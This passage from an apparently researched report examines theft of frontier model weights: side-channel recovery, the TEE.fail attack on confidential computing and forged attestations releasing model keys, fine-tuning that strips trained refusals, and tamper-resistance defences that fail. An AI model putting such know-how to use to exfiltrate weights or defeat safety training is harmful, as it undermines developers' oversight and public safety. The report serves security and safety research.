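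A thief may not need an exact copy. In the noise-free simulation, 5,000 recordings produced a working copy of the small classifier, although even 150,000 did not recover every weight exactly. Most of the errors were tiny, and rounding later in the calculation often removed their effects. In the malicious-circuit study, however, random bit errors sometimes changed a weight enormously, and the largest model began to lose accuracy when fewer than one bit in ten million was wrong.

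Qaiss and colleagues also found that keeping a few correctly recovered layers and retraining the rest took substantially less data than training a substitute from scratch. For a frontier model, though, training the missing layers could still be very expensive.

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues argue that some thieves need only a small fraction of the weights. Many companies adapt an open-weight model by fine-tuning it. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a much smaller set. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, LoRA might add two thin grids of 4,096 by 16. Together these hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. A thief could download the public model and steal only the additions.

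Nobody in these studies recovered such a set, and 131,072 is almost fourteen times as many parameters as *BarraCUDA* recovered from any one device. A real model would usually have additions in many layers, so the attacker would probably still face the problem of depth. The argument is most worrying for a company whose product is a lightly adapted public model on a device its customers own. It does not apply to closed frontier models, because the attacker has no public version to start from. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who targets a proprietary model must recover all of its weights.

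## Laboratory tests of hardware meant to hide weights from its operator

Confidential computing encrypts the link that Zhu and colleagues recorded, and it is also meant to hide the running model from the machine's operator. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell server chips with this feature, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer versions of it to their cloud customers. In October 2025, university researchers reported defeating an important part of it by physical means, with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

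### How the key to a model reaches the machine

If the weights are encrypted in storage, the key must still be protected, because the machine that runs the model needs it. Confidential computing gives the key only to an isolated part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and not even to the machine's administrators. A TEE can hold a single program, as with Intel's SGX, or a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The hardware stops the operating system outside the TEE from reading the TEE's memory and turns off debugging tools inside it.

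In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the encrypted weights are in ordinary cloud storage and a separate service holds the key. The key reaches the TEE in four steps:

1. The operator's machine starts a TEE containing a loader program, which holds no secrets of its own. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of that program and of the software beneath it.
2. The TEE presents an attestation document, which contains the fingerprint and a temporary public key. The hardware signs the document.
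3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those the developer has approved. If they match, it encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Other people can intercept this reply, but only the holder of the matching private key can open it.
4. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts the model.

An Nvidia accelerator adds a second TEE to the one on the host's processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the accelerator supplies its own attestation and agrees on a secret session key with the driver software in the processor's TEE. The processor then encrypts the weights again before sending them to the accelerator.

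The fingerprint proves only that an approved program is running, and an approved program could still leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect the loader's source code, build it independently and check that the results are identical. The developer also has to withdraw approval of any old version found to have a flaw, or an attacker could run that version to get the key.

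The key service also needs protection. The cloud company's service is the most convenient, but the company has physical access to it, and anyone who can edit its access rules can authorise themselves. Running the service on the developer's machine avoids this but takes difficult engineering. The service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively making this necessary. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

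### Which parts are encrypted

Confidential computing protects some of the places that hold weights by encryption and others only by access control, which blocks unauthorised requests to read the data but leaves it readable to anyone who can get at the memory some other way. The protection has changed over Nvidia's last three generations of data-centre hardware:

| Part of the system | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) | Vera Rubin |
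|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor's memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | Not on Nvidia's list of encrypted paths |
| Link between processor and accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between accelerators | Unencrypted in eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory (HBM) | Access control only | Probably access control only | Not on Nvidia's list of encrypted paths |

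Hopper's unencrypted links matter because large models need several accelerators. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a physical attacker could compromise data on these links, but equipment for reading them may be hard to obtain because they are proprietary.

Blackwell encrypts the links between up to eight accelerators in one confidential virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives a B200's usable memory as 183 gigabytes, so eight of them hold about 1.46 terabytes. That is enough for a trillion-parameter model in an 8-bit format but not in a 16-bit one. According to Nvidia's technical description, Vera Rubin extends the protected environment to a rack of 72 accelerators with up to 288 gigabytes each, or about 20.7 terabytes, so a developer could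 keep a very large model inside it. On older hardware, as Jain and colleagues point out, a single unprotected machine among those sharing a model breaks the protection.

Published accounts disagree about Blackwell's accelerator memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unprotected and that Blackwell introduces HBM encryption, but this went untested because no cloud company yet offered Blackwell in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid also write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of encrypted paths covers only copies between processor and accelerator, commands to the accelerator, and traffic between accelerators.

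Jain and colleagues state that HBM stays unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper for Nvidia mostly supports this, since it describes the accelerator as decrypting data on arrival in its protected memory. However, one sentence in the paper mentions keys for encrypting GPU memory without explaining what they cover. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode did not slow the accelerator's own calculations, which is expected if HBM is unencrypted but also possible if the chip decrypts each read fast enough.

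Nvidia advertises a "fully encrypted" environment for Vera Rubin, but the technologies it lists all protect connections between components. It does not list encryption for the HBM4 memory beside each accelerator. Encrypting that memory would take considerable engineering because it can move up to 22 terabytes a second.

Jain and colleagues conclude that someone who probed the hardware could still recover readable weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in confidential mode. This follows from the memory being unencrypted, but they cite no experiment in which anyone recovered weights this way. HBM is also probably much harder to reach than a memory module that plugs into a socket.

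*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security study of Nvidia's system, found that it secures bulk data, such as model weights, but does not always secure the information around that data. For example, the processor encrypts the contents of some commands to the accelerator but not the records that organise them. The study also found that Nvidia's proprietary components make independent analysis difficult, but it still called the system a major step forward.

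Lost speed is becoming a weaker reason to leave confidential computing off. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, compared the same Blackwell machine with the feature on and off. Inference lost about 1–3% of its speed with well-configured software and 30–40% with some standard configurations. Training on eight accelerators lost 10–13%. They assumed the system was secure and measured only the effect on speed. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names eleven cloud providers that are adopting Nvidia's version of confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave.

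### TEE.fail and two related attacks

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack, made public in October 2025, on the processor's part of this system. The researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to observe encrypted data travelling between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard type. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The researchers argue that a hobbyist could afford and assemble theirs.

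Current server processors are vulnerable because they encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same location always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without the key, which in some circumstances is enough to work out a short secret. Nvidia avoids the problem on the link to its accelerators by changing one of the encryption inputs with every message. Nertney and Mandakolathur call identical encrypted messages "unacceptable" because they could give an attacker information, but Nvidia's system depends on processor memory that still produces identical encrypted results when data repeats at the same location.

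Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted. They could use such a key to sign false attestations for software running unprotected on any processor. They could also present an Nvidia accelerator's attestation from a different computer as their own. They tested this on two applications, a service for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running entirely outside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

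The team extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. These processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from malicious software, but the encrypted data is still exposed on the physical connection to the memory.

The researchers also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps one master key inside the TEEs of all its participating machines. They obtained the master key without first extracting the machine's attestation key. Protecting only attestation keys better would therefore not be enough, because an application's own secrets are exposed too.

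Two other teams had published related attacks shortly before. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, lists the affected Intel processors:

| Attack | Memory | Affected Intel server processors | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | 3rd-generation Xeon | Reads encrypted traffic |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | 3rd-generation Xeon | Alters memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, and Xeon 6 | Reads encrypted traffic |

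WireTap came from the same universities as TEE.fail, Georgia Tech and Purdue. WireTap only observed data, whereas Battering RAM could corrupt data or plant a backdoor, according to Briefly's *Intel and AMD trusted enclaves, the backbone of network security*, a summary of Ars Technica's reporting. Both worked only on the older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail also worked on newer servers with the Intel and AMD processors normally paired with Hopper and Blackwell accelerators. Vera Rubin uses Nvidia's own Vera processor, which Chuang and colleagues did not test.

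Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that a TEE.fail attacker needs both physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The machine's operator would already have both, while a technician who could open the case but lacked an administrator's password would need help. Schneier's post describes the attack as taking three minutes, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts it at fifteen. Both figures presumably leave out the preparation.

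Even RAND's amateur attacker could afford TEE.fail's equipment, although the price excludes the expertise of a specialised university team. RAND's low scores for penetrating hardware security were for devices built to resist tampering, which these processors are not. Those scores now seem too low for attacks on confidential computing by a criminal group or an insider who already has a server.

### What a forged attestation would mean for a model's key

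Chuang and colleagues obtained keys, but they did not steal a frontier model's weights, test an AI company's key service or read an accelerator's memory. Their result matters for weight theft because the key service in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design checks only the attestation to determine whether a machine is safe. If the service accepted a forged attestation, it would release the model's key to software outside any protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had already listed forged signatures among the risks of their design in June 2025.

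A forger with the model's key and the encrypted weights could decrypt an exact copy, avoiding the obstacles that make side-channel theft of a large model so slow. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, whereas the weights in the earlier example take up two trillion bytes.

The compromised machine might be one that doesn't normally run the model. Flashbots, a research organisation that works on Ethereum, points out that an attestation identifies the type of processor, its updates and the software it started with, but not its location. Someone could keep a genuine server in a basement and still produce a valid attestation. A key service that accepts any up-to-date Intel machine therefore depends on the physical security of every such machine.

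The forger would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, a way to contact the key service, and a release policy that accepted his machine. A developer can make each of these harder to get. But cloud storage for encrypted weights may be less secure than the TEE, because the design assumes nobody can read the files without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that a thief could take encrypted weights now and keep them until a key leaks.

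No published test has completed this on a large model. Researchers have reported at least one attack on weights that exploited encrypted memory. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, from 2024, as an attack that extracted model weights through patterns in encrypted data. The entry is one line long and does not give the models' size, so it is weak evidence about frontier systems.

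### Why chipmakers exclude physical attacks

AMD announced that it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail because, according to its advisory *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel likewise wrote that the research did not change its position on such attacks.

Nvidia has published two different positions on physical attacks. In an August 2025 Nvidia white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal of the system, and write that devices attached to PCIe links or DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. They exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, a deployment guide, lists side channels and physical attacks among the things the system does not protect against, with no exception for simple ones.

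TEE.fail, an inexpensive attack on DDR memory, appears to be what the white paper calls a basic attack. But the white paper leaves it to the processor maker to protect that memory, and both Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what they promise to protect against. Nvidia's system could therefore meet the goal the company set in 2025 only if its suppliers' products did more than promised.

According to Chuang and colleagues, the chipmakers reason that these processors belong in data centres whose operators provide the physical security. Intel's earlier SGX, on ordinary PCs, did not use deterministic encryption, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Switching to deterministic encryption, which is simpler, raised the limit to one terabyte. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes a general trend towards TEEs with very low overhead,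 even when this makes them less resistant to physical attack. It concludes that users must trust the chipmaker to design the hardware properly and the cloud company to secure it.

This trade-off is defensible in a well-run data centre, where most threats arrive over the network. Confidential computing still makes it much harder for a hacker or a curious administrator to read the weights. An intruder would have to get past guards, install equipment on a live server and come back with the data. The Ethereum forum post calls such an attack "loud" because several people would probably have to know about it.

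Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, are supposed to address. His objection is strongest where the operator is the suspected thief. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote a definition from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, in which the aim is to make access by a machine's owner or operator economically or logically unviable. Spending $1,000 on equipment to get a model that cost many millions to train would be economically viable if there were no other obstacles.

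Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND requires a TEE with protection against physical attacks for SL4 and SL5. Intel and AMD say their current server TEEs do not provide that protection, so a developer aiming for those levels would have to add it some other way.

### Models on customers' premises

Nvidia promotes some deployments in which no independent data-centre operator guards the hardware. Its product page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Dell and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using Blackwell accelerators to protect proprietary models on business customers' premises. It also describes the speech company Deepgram keeping its voice models' weights encrypted on regulated customers' sites.

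Under Nvidia's deployment guide, the model's provider decides which software may receive the model key. The platform operator runs the hardware and keeps the service available, but the provider does not trust it with unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. The guide says that people with privileged access to the building's systems should not see the weights "through normal platform control", but it does not promise to stop them from getting the weights by opening the server.

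Many customers would have little reason to steal the weights. A bank or hospital caught doing so would face a lawsuit and serious damage to its reputation. But the provider also has to consider every customer's employees and contractors, including those who administer the server and can visit it alone. The threat of a lawsuit may not deter a customer controlled by a state.

### Fixes proposed since TEE.fail

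Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of current processors through a microcode update, which alters a processor's built-in instructions. The researchers therefore expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A lasting fix would need new hardware that can encrypt large memories without producing recognisable repetitions, and they consider building it an open research question.

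Users of TEEs have begun to check where a machine is. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* proposes combining evidence from the chipmaker and the data centre's operator to show that a genuine processor is in a particular company's facility. Intel has announced a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsement, aimed specifically at physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter approach, in which a key service accepts only individually listed processors known to be in secure places. Several blockchain projects were adopting such checks by 2026.

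Either check could stop someone from using a key extracted in a basement to impersonate a cloud server, but an attacker inside an approved building could still extract secrets because the processor itself would not be fixed. Location checks also require some of the trust in the operator that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer that trusts Microsoft's or Google's guards may accept this. For a model on a customer's own premises, a location check would only confirm that the server is in a building the customer controls.

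## Experiments on removing trained safeguards

Someone who steals a readable copy of a closed model gets a model trained to refuse certain requests. Whether those refusals would hinder the thief depends on how training works rather than on hardware. Researchers can study this with open-weight models, which they can download and change.

### What stays with the provider

Provider-side safeguards stay behind when someone copies the weights, while trained refusals travel with them. The consequences differ from one safeguard to the next:

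| Safeguard | Where it is | After theft |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | Separate programs | Lost at once |
| Monitoring for misuse | The provider's view of its traffic | Lost at once |
| Identity checks and account bans | The provider's account system | Lost at once |
| Rate limits | The provider's servers | Lost; only the thief's hardware limits use |
| Standing instructions placed before each conversation | Text the provider adds | Lost; the thief can write others |
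| Patches and withdrawal | The provider's control of every copy | No effect on the stolen copy |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Copied with the model, but the thief can change them |

A thief who also took the filter programs could run the model without them. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 post by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes external safeguards as trivial to disable when a developer publishes them alongside a model's weights. The institute still recommends publishing them because they help against accidents and unsophisticated users, but someone capable of stealing a frontier model would know how to disable them.

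Losing the ability to monitor use may matter most. A provider can notice that an account keeps returning to the same dangerous subject, investigate, and close the account. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once weights are public, a developer can no longer observe how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. A developer whose weights are stolen has the same problem, and may not know about the theft.

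A developer also can't patch or withdraw a stolen copy of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and could not have recalled in the same way. That model had more than three million downloads a month. Websites can at least stop hosting a published model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this doesn't affect a thief who already has a private copy.

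Developers with opposite commercial interests agree that safeguards can be removed. Google DeepMind (2025), which keeps its best models closed, wrote when updating its safety rules that "access to model weights allows removal of most safeguards". Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models and would benefit if safeguards survived publication. They conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after the weights are released, and that a small amount of further training can undo it.

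### Why refusals are easier to change than knowledge

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text drawn from trillions of tokens, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that it acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage. The developer then uses far less data to train the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) puts the safety data of that period at thousands or millions of examples. A million examples of 500 tokens each would total 500 million tokens, or one twenty-thousandth of a ten-trillion-token pretraining set.

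Both stages adjust the same numbers:

released weights = weights after pretraining + changes from later training

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights again, and nothing in the weight file marks the developer's earlier changes as permanent. An ordinary customer can only send text to the model, so they can't change its refusals this way, but someone who holds the file can write new values into it.

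Safety training makes a refusal the most likely reply to a dangerous request, but it usually leaves the knowledge needed to answer in the weights. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Further training can therefore make the model answer again without teaching it the subject.

Qi and colleagues inferred from their experiments that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. This explanation fits the results well, but it is based on how models behaved after fine-tuning. It also describes the methods of 2023, and developers have since put much more effort into safety training.

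### The experiments of 2023

Qi and colleagues, most of them at Princeton and Virginia Tech, fine-tuned the smallest chat version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service without seeing its weights. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in eleven categories that the companies' usage rules prohibited. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that got a 5, the most harmful score.

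They tried ordinary, harmless training data of the kind a business might use to make a model more helpful, as well as small amounts of data meant to weaken refusals. Both kinds made the models more harmful:

| Model | Kind of data | Most harmful replies before | Most harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Harmless | 0–0.6% | 12–19% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Meant to weaken refusals | 0–0.3% | 50–80% |
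| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmless | 4.5–5.5% | 24–32% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Meant to weaken refusals | 0–1.8% | 87–92% |

The ranges cover different sets of data, and those for the weakening data give results at the full strength of each test. The starting rates for the same model differ because the researchers placed different standing instructions before the conversation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this alone moved the rate between 0% and 5.5%, so a provider's standing instructions have some effect, and a thief would lose them.

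The results from harmless data are better evidence that refusals are fragile, because nobody was trying to remove them. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A network can lose an earlier behaviour when it trains on something else, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training a model to be more helpful may also work directly against training it to decline. Refusals weakened unevenly, and those for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those that weakened most.

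Other groups soon found similar effects in larger models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews this work, including a study in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. The two models differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that removing safeguards costs about five orders of magnitude less than training a frontier model.

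### Whether newer models resist better

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what a malicious user could turn it into. OpenAI had filtered the model's pretraining data for hazardous material and given it extensive safety training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to near 0%. The model kept its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so a thief could remove the refusals without giving up general capability.

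Refusals can hide a model's abilities. In one biology test by Wallace and colleagues, the released model scored zero on written questions because it would not answer them. After the team trained it further, it scored above the human experts. The team attributes the gains in biology partly to the missing refusals and partly to additional training in the subject, so knowledge the model already had doesn't explain the whole improvement.

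OpenAI's researchers knew the model thoroughly and used the company's own training system, advantages that most thieves would lack. They also assumed an adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing, but that budget was for making the model as dangerous as possible, a much more ambitious goal than stopping it from refusing.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), a November paper on repairing damaged refusals, treats it as well established that safety-trained models often refuse far fewer harmful requests after being adapted to a specialised field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove. Casper and colleagues go further and write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.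 If so, developers can only make removal harder. Separate research on tamper resistance examines whether they can make it hard enough.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that safeguards barely impeded its hacking tests of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Only DeepSeek's model refused at all, and it did so occasionally. Because these models had few relevant refusals to remove, the tests can't show how well a determined developer's safety training would resist removal. The institute separately says that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

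Researchers also measure success at removing safeguards in different ways, and some measures make removal look more dangerous than others. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared two automatic judges on fine-tuned Llama models, one that checked whether the model complied with a request and one that checked whether the reply was harmful. Every model complied more often than it gave a harmful reply, because some answers were neither refusals nor dangerous. So a refusal rate near 0% does not mean that nearly every answer would help an attacker. Qi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by scoring harmfulness, but they used GPT-4 to judge whether replies broke usage rules, and a reply can break the rules without being accurate enough to use.

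### From open-weight models to stolen ones

No published experiment has altered the stolen weights of a frontier model. Most of the evidence comes from models whose developers published the weights. It might not apply to closed models, which may be larger and may have been trained more thoroughly to refuse harmful requests.

Some of the evidence comes from closed models. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies at a higher rate than Llama 2, even though the researchers could only send training data to OpenAI and had almost no control over how it was used. OpenAI screened the data but blocked none of their attempts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites another 2023 study that removed a closed model's protections through its provider's fine-tuning service.

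A thief would face fewer obstacles than those researchers did. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the data, add its own safety examples, test the finished model and refuse to deploy it. When Qi and colleagues added such examples while fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of replies rated most harmful fell from 92% to 23% in one test, still well above the original 2%. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, lists several closed models that OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune, and notes that Google has safety measures in place. None of these controls applies on the thief's own machines, so refusals that can fail under a provider's supervision should be easier to remove there.

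More recently, Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, the same kind of training that had removed gpt-oss's refusals, to compare what the two models knew about biology. They also used a version of the closed model o3 that does not refuse. They don't report refusal rates for either closed model, so it is unclear how completely the training worked. Their work does show that OpenAI can produce versions of its closed models without the usual refusals and finds them useful for research. OpenAI has advantages a thief lacks, including the original training software, but the published numbers give no reason to think that closed weights have any property that would stop someone else from doing the same.

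For some purposes, a thief might not need to change the weights. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, with leading closed American models. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In that state, the strongest American model completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. A thief would have roughly that version of the model. Hacking may be a special case, because defenders need many of the same skills and developers may train their models to refuse fewer requests about hacking than about biology.

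A stolen closed model may also be more dangerous than a published one. A developer that intends to publish weights knows that people will alter them and can test altered versions beforehand. OpenAI did so, and according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers concluded that even the maliciously trained version did not reach the company's "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. By then OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. A developer may judge a model at that level acceptable as a supervised service, but a stolen copy would run without the supervision that judgment relied on. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accounts for this by defining misuse to include harm that people do with stolen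 models as well as deployed ones, and by setting separate requirements for securing the weights.

### What a thief would still need

The lack of safeguards matters only once the thief can run the model. An open-weight release normally comes with software, documentation and a community of users who have already solved common problems. Stolen weights may come with none of these, so the thief would have to obtain or reconstruct the architecture, then write software to run the model across many accelerators. Nobody has published a measurement of how long this would take for a closed frontier model.

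The hardware requirement is also substantial. Even in an 8-bit format, the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would need several data-centre accelerators. Fine-tuning usually needs more memory than inference, because the computer also has to keep track of how to change the weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that the largest open-weight models require so much computing power and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. But RAND's experts expected the groups stealing frontier weights by physical means to be mostly well-resourced anyway. The hardware would be a much bigger obstacle for a lone insider, unless he passed the weights to someone else.

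Running costs are less of an obstacle once a suitable system exists. UK AISI estimates that the simulated network attack in its tests would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt at it cost roughly $85 at the advertised prices of two closed models, and would have cost an estimated $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models. A thief running a private system would probably pay more per token, because commercial providers spread the cost of their machines over many customers.

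Only one person or group needs the skill to remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues observe that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and release the result to people who could not have altered it themselves. A thief could do the same with stolen weights, although recipients would still need the hardware to run them.

Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge or skill it lacks. Even after OpenAI tried to maximise gpt-oss's abilities, the model did worse than o3 on all but one of the company's biology benchmarks, and it remained well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Similarly, the safeguards on Kimi K3, the Chinese model that the British and American institutes tested, did not stop it from trying to write attacks on flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser. But in all 41 tasks it failed to reach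 the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The leading closed models, with their system-level safeguards off, reached it in 20 of the 41 on average.

In 2024 some critics dismissed worries about bypassed safeguards because the models' dangerous answers were naive and impractical. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, accepted that the immediate hazard was moderate but argued for studying the failures before models became more capable. The results for the closed models suggest that the critics' point no longer holds, at least for hacking, for the models a thief would most want. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

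## Experiments on safeguards built to survive tampering

A developer can't stop a thief from changing weights on the thief's own machines, but it can try to make the changes slow, expensive or useless, so that a stolen model stays fairly safe even when its provider no longer controls it. As with refusals, most of the evidence comes from open-weight models.

### What tamper resistance measures

Tamper resistance is the effort someone needs to restore an ability that the developer tried to suppress or leave out. Researchers usually measure it in fine-tuning steps, each of which runs a batch of examples through the model and slightly adjusts the weights. Some studies instead use tokens of training text, amount of computation or dollars.

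Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a formal definition. For a model with weights θ and an attack A, they count the updates until the model's error on the forbidden task falls to a chosen threshold ε:

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which the error after t updates is at most ε

A model's resistance to a family of attacks is the smallest number of training updates that any attack in the family needs to restore the blocked ability. Researchers can count updates only for the attacks they try, and a better attack might need fewer. The claim that a model "resists 10,000 steps" means that certain training runs of that length failed to restore the ability, though a different run might succeed much sooner.

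In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if it restores dangerous knowledge and the model stays useful for ordinary work, since a thief gains little from a model that no longer works properly. They also judge the defense by whether the model stays useful, because a safeguard that ruins the model isn't worth having.

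### Training against simulated tampering

One approach aims to produce weights on which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress, by simulating the attack during training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a well-known version by Tamirisa and colleagues. The developer simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning on the current model, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same tampering would do less damage. The developer repeats this many times, while a separate objective keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to what it was.

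A related defence links harmful and ordinary tasks inside the model, so that training it to give better harmful answers makes it worse at everything else.

Developers can train a model only against attacks they have thought of, and Casper and colleagues note that existing methods use a narrow range of attacks. Inventors of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best ones last only several hundred training steps. Models whose defences survive repeated fine-tuning tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

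*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and *TamperBench* (2026) both repeat the figure of several hundred steps, but they appear to take it from the same review, so they don't independently confirm it. *TamperBench* also reports new tests of 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, in which defences added after pretraining were largely unsuccessful. Kuo and colleagues tested two defences built to withstand fine-tuning and found that both are also vulnerable to simpler methods.

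### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that suppresses a finished model's knowledge of a chosen subject. In one form, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that dangerous material no longer produces the same internal activity as before, while harmless material still does. This makes it hard for the model to give useful answers about the dangerous subject, even to a user who gets past its refusals.

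A released model may behave well and still contain hazardous knowledge. Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning has tended to obscure this knowledge instead of removing it. Li and colleagues point out that unlearning optimises the current weights to make dangerous answers less likely, but does not limit how quickly further training could change those weights.

Li and colleagues tested this on a two-billion-parameter model that had never learned a set of facts about twenty authors. They applied several unlearning methods as a precaution, then trained the model on other facts about the same authors. During this training, a score for reproducing the right answers rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with one method and from 0.112 to 0.326 with another. The methods differed greatly in how well they suppressed answers at first, but every model then learned a substantial amount.

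### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Since knowledge is hard to remove once a model has it, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the unfiltered text and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

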